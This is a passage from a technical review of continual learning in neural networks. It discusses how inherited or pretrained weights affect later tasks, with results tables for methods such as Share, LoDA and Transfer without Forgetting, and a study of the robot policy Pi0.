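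Coverage is the share of later movement, in squared length, that lies within the scaffold. If an image's features move 3 units along a scaffold direction and 1 unit at right angles to it, the coverage is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Measured coverage was much lower, ranging from 2.67% to 12.07% in the final task on CIFAR-100, so most of the movement lay outside the scaffold. Coverage was still higher than for comparable random directions at every change of task, for all four networks on both datasets.

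To test whether the early task was responsible, they started with networks that were identical after the first task, trained them on two different second tasks, and then gave both versions the same later data. On the first shared task, each version's features moved more within the scaffold from its own second task than within the other's. This held in all eight combinations of network and dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it persisted through a second shared task. The two scaffolds also overlapped, by 44% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and 14% to 59% on CIFAR-100. The experiment used only one way of dividing each dataset's classes into second tasks, so a different pair of tasks might have a stronger or weaker effect.

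Deng and colleagues then restricted movement during the final task by penalizing any change in the stored old images' features along the scaffold. For comparison, they penalized random directions, first with the same strength and then with a strength chosen to remove about the same amount of movement. The table gives average CIFAR-10 accuracy on the new task over its five training passes.

| Network | Scaffold restricted | Random directions, same strength | Random directions, same movement removed |
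|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.43% | 74.40% | 89.02% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 70.60% | 70.95% | 82.32% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 76.13% | 80.88% | 82.60% |
| MLP-Mixer | 64.17% | 72.48% | 72.50% |

Restricting the scaffold slowed new learning more than either alternative did, including on CIFAR-100. Across all eight combinations, the difference ranged from 0.35 to 8.32 points at equal strength and from 6.47 to 21.58 points with equal movement removed. Three of the eight differences at equal strength could be due to chance. Accuracy on old tasks did not change in a consistent direction.

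The penalty experiment suggests that networks rely on their early directions of change to learn new tasks. It doesn't show whether a different early task would have helped or hindered that learning. The restricted scaffold also combined runs with different task orders, all starting from the same pretrained weights, so some of its directions may come from ImageNet rather than the early CIFAR tasks. A method that protects old tasks by blocking the directions they used could still make new tasks harder to learn.

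### Shortcuts from an earlier task

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a coloured mark that happens to appear on every picture of one class. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) tested sequences of two or more tasks and found that reliance on a shortcut can pass from an earlier task to the model learned for a later one. Reliance on a shortcut from a later task can also harm performance on an earlier one.

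Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, propose a way to detect a related problem. They name their measure, the Einstellung Rigidity Index, after the tendency of people to miss a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind. It compares a network that continues from an earlier task with one trained from scratch, using three numbers:

- the difference in the time they take to reach a set accuracy;
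- the difference in their final accuracy;
- the difference in how much accuracy each loses when the shortcut disappears.

A network that learns faster, ends at least as high and depends more on the shortcut has probably gained its speed by exploiting it.

Gu and Shi trained a ResNet-18 on eight groups of classes from CIFAR-100 and then on four new groups. In the second task, every image in two of the groups had the same magenta square in its corner. At test time they covered the square in black to see how much the network depended on it.

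| Network before the second task | With the square | Square covered | Groups without the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.8% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| First-task weights, ordinary training | 60.0% | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| First-task weights, old examples replayed | 60.1% | 67.6% | 79.6% |
| First-task weights, generated old examples replayed | 38.1% | 50.2% | 73.0% |

When the square was covered, the fresh network lost 2.0 points and the network that continued with ordinary training gained 9.5. The third number of the index is therefore −2.0 − 9.5 = −11.5 points, which indicates that the continued network depended less on the shortcut than the fresh one did. The inherited networks usually reached moderate accuracy sooner. On the groups without the square, they also finished well ahead of the fresh network, except when they replayed generated examples, which left them only a small lead.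 Gu and Shi conclude that this experiment did not produce the rigidity their index is meant to detect.

The experiment could not have shown a shortcut carried over from the first task, because the square appeared only in the second. The square was also the same in both marked groups, so it could separate them from the other two groups but not from each other. A direct test would put the square in the first task, remove it or change its meaning in the second, and compare the result with that of a network whose first task had no square.

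### How quickly a good start wears off

Continued training lets a network replace unsuitable features, but it also degrades useful ones. In *Transfer without Forgetting*, Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and then on a sequence of ten-class CIFAR-100 tasks, replaying stored examples. Most layers stayed close to their starting point, and the last block changed most. With each new task, the features in the upper layers became worse at distinguishing the Tiny ImageNet classes. They conclude that only the first CIFAR task benefits fully from the pretraining, because each later task starts from weights that have drifted further from the pretrained ones.

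Their remedy keeps an untouched copy of the pretrained network and adds a penalty that pulls the trained network's features towards the copy's. A small learned module selects which parts of the features the penalty applies to, so the network can still change the rest. On CIFAR-100, this raised final accuracy from 44.01% to 56.83% with 500 stored examples and from 57.84% to 64.46% with 2,000. On bird species, with 1,000 stored examples, it raised final accuracy by only a percentage point.

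These scores average over all the classes seen so far, so they also improve when a network forgets less. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored examples, the method's forgetting score was 23.89, compared with 48.72 for a strong replay method without the copy, so the gain doesn't prove that the pretrained features helped the network learn later tasks better.

The content of the first task still mattered after all this training. When Boschini and colleagues replaced Tiny ImageNet with house numbers as the first task, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored examples fell from 64.46% to 56.15% for their method and from 58.05% to 52.29% for the replay method. Keeping a copy of the inherited weights helped with either first task, but less when their features were poorly matched to the later tasks.

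Chen and colleagues offer broader evidence that keeping earlier features helps. They compared methods that keep training a ResNet-50 and measured transfer with their few-example classifier. On Split-CIFAR100, with five examples per class, the rank correlation between remembering old tasks and transferring well was 0.92 when training started from random weights and 0.86 when it started from ImageNet weights. On five tasks that each had one class from every CIFAR-100 category, the correlations were only 0.3 and 0.16, which could be due to chance.

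Part of this correlation may arise because the two methods that forgot least when starting from random weights could use all the data from earlier tasks, which would improve their features whether or not they forgot less. When starting from ImageNet weights, the method with the best transfer trained each new head first and then the whole network, with a tenth of the usual learning rate. It kept more of its ability on ImageNet than the other methods did, although it forgot slightly more of the later tasks than some of them.

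Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, tested whether the benefit of good early features lasts over a longer sequence. They split Tiny ImageNet into 20 tasks, trained a network on 18 of them in turn, and measured the quality of its features by how well it could learn the other two. Training on the first few tasks together gave the network better features than learning them one at a time, but the advantage did not last through all 18 tasks. The network that learned the first tasks one at a time also improved its features from task to task, so the advantage may have shrunk partly because that network caught up.

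To see features being lost, Zhang and colleagues built artificial tasks that alternated between two known sets of features. The network's filters moved closer to the first set during tasks that used it and away from it during the others. The filters' match with the true features levelled off at about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

They then gave each unit an on-off switch for each task, so that training on a task changed only the units that task used. With the switches, the match rose close to 1. On Tiny ImageNet, the switches raised the average accuracy on the two held-out tasks from 58.6% to 61.0%, while methods that only reduced forgetting reached at most 59.9%.

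Protecting features permanently did much worse than protecting them only while they were not in use. On the artificial tasks, HAT, which fixes a unit's weights once a task has claimed it, scored 1.10 (higher is better), against 1.98 for ordinary training and 2.74 for the switches. Zhang and colleagues argue that one task rarely has enough examples to learn a feature precisely, so later tasks need to be able to refine it. A W that stays fixed after the first task cannot drift, but it also keeps any inaccuracy in the features it learned from that task's data.

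## Large pretrained models as the shared matrix

In BatchEnsemble (Wen et al., 2020), W was trained on the benchmark's first task, such as five classes of small photographs. In most recent work, the first task is pretraining on a very large dataset, and all the benchmark tasks come later. Researchers usually download the pretrained network, freeze it, and train prompts, adapters or LoRA updates for each later task. Prompts are learned vectors that a transformer processes alongside the words or image patches. Adapters are small trainable layers placed between the frozen ones. In a typical image experiment, the frozen network has about 86 million parameters, and the parts trained on later tasks have about 0.6 million.

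Broad pretraining should reduce the harm from inheritance, since first tasks with more classes transferred better in small networks. It could also hide the harm if it already covered the benchmark's classes, because the later tasks would then leave little to learn and a good score would not show what would happen on a new kind of task. Many of these studies also lack a from-scratch baseline or random-weight control, so they compare ways of using a pretrained matrix without testing whether inheriting it helped.

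### One robot policy with three starting points

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares pretrained and untrained versions of Pi0, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters. Such models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Pi0's developers started from PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text, and then trained it on a large collection of robot demonstrations.

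The researchers trained three versions of Pi0: one from random weights, one from PaliGemma's weights without the robot pretraining, and one from the fully pretrained weights. Each version learned ten tasks in turn from demonstrations in LIBERO, a robotics benchmark, with instructions such as "put the bowl on the stove". While learning a new task, it also replayed 10, 100 or 1,000 stored moments from each earlier task (about 0.2%, 2% or 20% of that task's data).

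The table gives averages over three task sequences with 1,000 stored moments per task. Success is the share of attempts that succeed just after training on a task. Forgetting is the average drop in that share during later tasks, in percentage points, so a negative number means old skills improved.

| Starting weights | Success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.5% | −3.9 |
| Images and text | 89.9% | 1.6 |
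| Images, text and robot data | 86.3% | −3.2 |
| Random, in a much smaller network | 67.8% | 19.1 |

Pretraining on images and text raised success by 24 points. PaliGemma had probably seen many pictures of bowls and stoves, but this pretraining could not have taught it to control a robot. With robot data added to the pretraining, success was 2.8 to 5.0 points lower on all three sequences. The pretraining closest to the later tasks therefore did not produce the best starting point when there was plenty of replay.

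The version with random weights had the lowest forgetting score, but it succeeded in fewer than two-thirds of its attempts. A model that never learned a task well can only drop a little. A fall from 40% to zero counts as 40 points and a fall from 90% to zero counts as 90, although both models have lost everything. The researchers therefore also divide each drop by the success rate just after training. On a fourth, more varied sequence with 10 stored moments per task, a pretrained robot model called GR00T lost 76.6 points and the small network lost 33.9. Relative to their starting success rates of 85.1% and 36.7%, the losses were about 90% and 92%.

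The same problem affects methods that freeze W. These methods forget nothing, even if they learn little from later tasks, so only accuracy on the later tasks can show whether the inherited matrix suits them.

Pretraining reduced forgetting more when there was less replay. With 10 stored moments, all three versions of Pi0 forgot a lot, but the fully pretrained one forgot least and kept part of its ability on some tasks. Robot pretraining therefore helped preserve old skills when replay was scarce, although it had not helped the model learn new ones. In repeated runs on the same three sequences, the fully pretrained version forgot 58.3 points with 10 moments, 11.7 with 100 and 0.1 with 1,000. The small network forgot 71.0, 46.3 and 26.2 points.

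Model size explains part of the resistance to forgetting. When the researchers trained Pi0 variants of different sizes from random weights, the smallest forgot 11.0 points and the largest improved by 5.2. Size may also have weakened the random-weights baseline, since there was very little data for training a 3-billion-parameter network. The small network, with about 15 million parameters, did slightly better from random weights than Pi0 did. The random-weights Pi0 baseline also carried its weights from task to task, so it did not truly start each task from scratch.

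Only some of the pretrained weights in this study stayed frozen. Pi0's vision encoder trained in full, while its language and action parts trained through LoRA. GR00T comes closer to a fixed matrix, because its vision and language parts were frozen and only the part that outputs movements trained. It still lost 75 points on one sequence without replay, because all ten tasks trained that part.

When the researchers retrained Pi0 on an earlier task, it regained its previous best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small network needed 33% to 187%. They conclude that Pi0 had kept much of its knowledge of the task. They didn't test a version of Pi0 that started from random weights, so the results can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of model size.

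### A shared basis that changes between tasks

Share, a method from Kaushik and colleagues, reuses directions from one or more earlier LoRA updates. It places the updates' B matrices side by side, subtracts their average, and applies a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the variation they account for. The top k directions become the columns of a matrix β. The same steps on the A matrices give a matrix α.

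A task's update is then (βε₁)(αε₂)ᵀ. The basis matrices β and α are frozen, and only the small coefficient matrices ε₁ and ε₂ are trained for each task. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-32 LoRA update has two matrices of 24,576 numbers each. With 32 basis directions and eight columns of coefficients, ε₁ and ε₂ have 256 numbers each, about a hundredth as many.

Share can also widen the basis for a new task. It makes temporary copies of the top few directions and trains them together with new coefficients. This takes about 450,000 trainable parameters across the network, which the reported figure of 12,000 per task excludes. Afterwards, Share rebuilds the earlier tasks' updates from the old basis, adds the new task's update, and repeats the decomposition to get a revised basis. It then projects each earlier update onto the revised basis to get new coefficients, which requires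 no old data. The basis keeps a fixed number of directions, so a direction that only one task needs can be dropped.

The table lists results on six language tasks in the order the model learned them. Scores are accuracies, except for the grammar and similarity tasks, which use correlations multiplied by 100. For the third column, Kaushik and colleagues retrained the coefficients at the end, with access to data from earlier tasks.

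| Task | Share | Share, coefficients retrained | Separate LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 55.99 | 59.81 | 59.56 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 68.38 | 86.99 | 86.76 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 73.29 | 77.62 | 77.61 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 88.91 | 90.80 | 90.81 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 91.95 | 92.66 | 92.53 |
| Is the review positive? | 93.58 | 93.39 | 93.35 |

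Share trailed separate LoRA updates by 18.4 points on the second task, 4.3 on the third and 1.9 on the fourth, and the gap had disappeared by the sixth. This would be expected if a basis from a single task is too narrow and later revisions widen it. But the last two tasks have far more training examples than the others, and Kaushik and colleagues report only one task order, so the amount of data could explain some of the trend.

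The paraphrase score shows how badly a narrow basis can fail. The benchmark's validation set has 408 sentence pairs, of which 279 are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 68.38%, which is exactly what Share scored. The model had probably learned nothing about the task. The score did not change over four revisions of the basis, because the recalculated coefficients could only reproduce the failed update. Retraining the coefficients on the final basis raised accuracy to 86.99%, so by then the basis contained the directions the task needed, but the task could not use them without the old data.

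Kaushik and colleagues cite the rise in the grammar score from 56.00 to 59.81 as evidence that later tasks help earlier ones, but the score rose only in the version that trained again on old data. Without that retraining, it ended at 55.99.

The paper does not compare Share with a basis that is set once and never revised. The closest evidence comes from varying the number of temporary directions on the implication task. Accuracy was 69.7% with one direction, 73.3% with two, 74.4% with three and 73.3% with four. Training more than one direction for a new task therefore seems to help, but the paper reports no result for zero directions, which would correspond to a fixed basis.

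A much broader basis still missed part of what some tasks needed. Kaushik and colleagues gave Share 500 public LoRA updates for the language model Mistral-7B, in batches of 50. On nine tasks of other kinds, Share averaged 55.89 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers, against 73.75 for updates trained separately for each task. Share's score was between 53% and 95% of the separate update's, depending on the task. TIES, which merges the updates into a single model, averaged 21.12.

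### Separating shared from task-specific directions

Other LoRA methods reduce forgetting by restricting each new update to directions that earlier tasks barely use. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning*, argue that this discards useful shared directions and may leave the new task with directions that it also barely uses. Their method, LoDA, gives each layer one update for shared directions and another for task-specific ones.

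The method is based on how one training step changes a layer's output. If a layer has a LoRA update BA and input x, and A is fixed, one step on B with learning rate η changes the output by −η‖Ax‖² times the gradient of the error with respect to the output. Learning is therefore faster along directions in which the input is large. For x = (3, 1), a step with A as a unit vector along the first direction changes the output nine times as much as a step with A as a unit vector along the second.

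The table shows invented totals of ‖Ax‖², summed over all the examples, for three directions.

| Direction | Earlier tasks | New task | New divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| b | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

A method that only avoids earlier tasks would choose direction c, along which the new task can hardly learn. LoDA instead uses a, which has the largest sum, for the shared update, and b, which has the largest ratio, for the task-specific one. He, Cheng and colleagues found that on ImageNet-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs, the directions chosen by older methods had a ratio close to 1, so they were about as active for the new task as for earlier ones.

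After each task, LoDA adds both updates to W, with the task-specific one at full strength because it barely affects earlier tasks. It multiplies the shared update along each direction by λe_new / (λe_new + e_old), where e_new and e_old are the totals in the table and λ is 3. For direction a, this gives 240/340, or 0.71. After nine earlier tasks with a total of 100 each, it would be 240/1,140, or 0.21, so a late task has much less influence on shared directions than an early one. Unlike BatchEnsemble, LoDA lets task 3 inherit what task 2 learned, but it also lets later tasks change the matrix that earlier tasks use.

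He, Cheng and colleagues tested the parts separately on ImageNet-A and on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's objects in other styles, such as drawings. The table gives accuracy over all classes at the end of the sequence.

| Update | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks | ImageNet-A, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 72.09% | 68.25% | 53.24% | 45.21% |
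| Shared directions only | 79.19% | 76.59% | 59.62% | 51.70% |
| Task-specific directions only | 79.22% | 75.70% | 59.89% | 51.20% |
| Both | 81.05% | 78.62% | 61.27% | 53.85% |

Adding shared directions to task-specific ones raised accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points with ten tasks and by 2.7 to 2.9 points with twenty. The larger gain with smaller tasks fits the pattern that inheritance helps more when each task has less data. The choice of directions also mattered, since task-specific updates along random directions scored 68.23% on ImageNet-R with ten tasks, worse than ordinary LoRA.

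These scores combine how well the model learned each task with how much it remembered, so the gains may come mostly from less forgetting. Every version started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The experiments therefore show how to share LoRA updates on a good base, but not what the base contributed. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A also consist of ImageNet classes, so the later tasks involved objects that the network had already learned to classify.

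### Test tasks that pretraining already covered

A model's pretraining data may include the test images themselves, other images of the same classes, or images of a similar kind. Copies of test images are the easiest overlap to find. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, and reports a search of CLIP's pretraining data for images from 35 test datasets. The search found no copies from nine of the datasets. The median share of copied images was 2.2% and the largest was 21.5%. Earlier work with similar rates found minimal changes in overall performance, so copied images probably explain little of a pretrained model's accuracy.

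Overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes can matter more. In *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022), researchers tested a frozen CLIP model on continual-learning benchmarks without training it on any of the tasks, and it beat the leading methods of the time. They warn that CLIP's pretraining data may have included some of the test classes. If a model can do well on a benchmark without learning any of its tasks, the benchmark measures the breadth of pretraining rather than the ability to keep learning.

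*Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removed this overlap by manually deleting 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they matched or resembled classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. It pretrained a transformer on the other 611, froze it, and trained adapters on the later tasks. Two older continual-learning methods averaged 66.89% and 68.25% with this pretraining and 46.88% and 32.42% without it, gains of 20 and 36 points even though the later classes were new. However, the remaining 611 classes are still everyday photographs, so they are still generally similar to the images in the later tasks.

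*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) shows how much the overlap can inflate scores. It compares three methods that learn prompts for a frozen transformer, including its own, MISA, on a standard pretrained network and on the one trained on 611 classes. The table gives final accuracy without replay, with the standard network's score first.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
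|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | 56.8% → 42.7% | 48.7% → 31.2% | 29.2% → 26.7% |
| MVP | 62.6% → 35.5% | 52.8% → 26.8% | 32.0% → 24.2% |
| MISA | 81.0% → 53.8% | 74.8% → 47.4% | 43.9% → 35.9% |

MISA lost about 27 points on each of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose classes had been removed from the pretraining data, and 8 points on ImageNet-R. Some of the loss on the first two must come from the network being weaker, since it was trained on fewer classes and images. The loss on ImageNet-R gives a rough idea of that effect, though some of its classes were probably removed too. As a fraction of its starting score, MISA still lost about twice as much on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so overlap with the pretraining classes probably accounts for a good part of the drop.

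The ranking of the methods also changed. With the standard network, MVP beat DualPrompt by 5.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. With the overlap removed, DualPrompt beat MVP by 7.2 and 4.4 points. Scores varied by up to 5 points between runs, so the exact margins are uncertain, but the method that does best on a familiar benchmark may not do best on unfamiliar tasks.

The advantage from overlap between pretraining data and later tasks can fade if the inherited weights keep training. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) started a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights and trained it on Split Mini-ImageNet, whose classes come from ImageNet itself. A linear classifier on the pretrained features initially did well on the later tasks, but training on one five-class task after another quickly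 eroded this advantage. Hess and colleagues suggest that the sequence didn't maintain these features because no single task could have taught them. Freezing W would have kept them, but a high score would then mostly reflect what the network had already learned about the same classes.

### Data far from the pretraining set

Removing similar classes does not show how a pretrained matrix performs on images of a different kind, and it can be hard to tell which datasets contain such images. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) compared ImageNet's class names with those of Meta-Album, a collection of image datasets from many fields, by matching words and measuring similarity in meaning. It found significant similarities even for datasets of satellite images and pictures of human actions. A satellite dataset may therefore be less new to a pretrained network than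 it appears, although images with matching class names can look very different, as a harbour does from above and from the ground.

The MISA experiments with the 611-class network also included NCH, a dataset of microscope images of healthy and cancerous human bowel tissue. These images are further from the pretraining data. Final accuracy was 61.8% for MISA, 49.4% for DualPrompt and 43.5% for MVP. A method that kept training the whole network, with a penalty on changes to important weights, reached 32.6%. These scores are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-100, because NCH has only nine classes.

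Keeping the pretrained network frozen therefore worked better here than continuing to train it. The comparison included neither a network trained only on the tissue images nor a frozen random network, so we can't tell from it whether the ImageNet features helped or hurt the methods. The small-network experiments of Rosenfeld and Tsotsos did include networks trained from scratch. These did better than ImageNet features on handwritten characters and sketches, so broad pretraining on photographs did not remove the harm there.

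The robot-policy study suggests the opposite. The model pretrained only on images and text had to learn a new kind of output, yet it did far better than the model that started from random weights. However, its inputs were still pictures of everyday objects and instructions in ordinary language, which PaliGemma had learned to process. Microscope images and handwritten characters differ from ImageNet in the input itself, so a frozen first layer can discard information that later layers cannot recover.

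### When more pretraining makes later training harder

More pretraining does not always produce a better starting point. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after further training to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Both versions were pretrained, so the result doesn't mean that a fresh network would have done better than either.

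Springer and colleagues attribute the loss to weights that become more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so fine-tuning does more damage to the model's existing abilities. Tahir and colleagues found a related effect in a small network, where limiting how far the weights moved during the first task improved transfer to the second.

Greater sensitivity to change should matter little if W stays frozen after pretraining and a later task trains only a new head. LoRA, masks and fast weights all alter the matrix that the later task uses, so a longer-trained W could also be harder for them to adapt. Testing this would require applying the same small set of task parameters to checkpoints of one model from different points in pretraining and comparing their accuracy on the later task.
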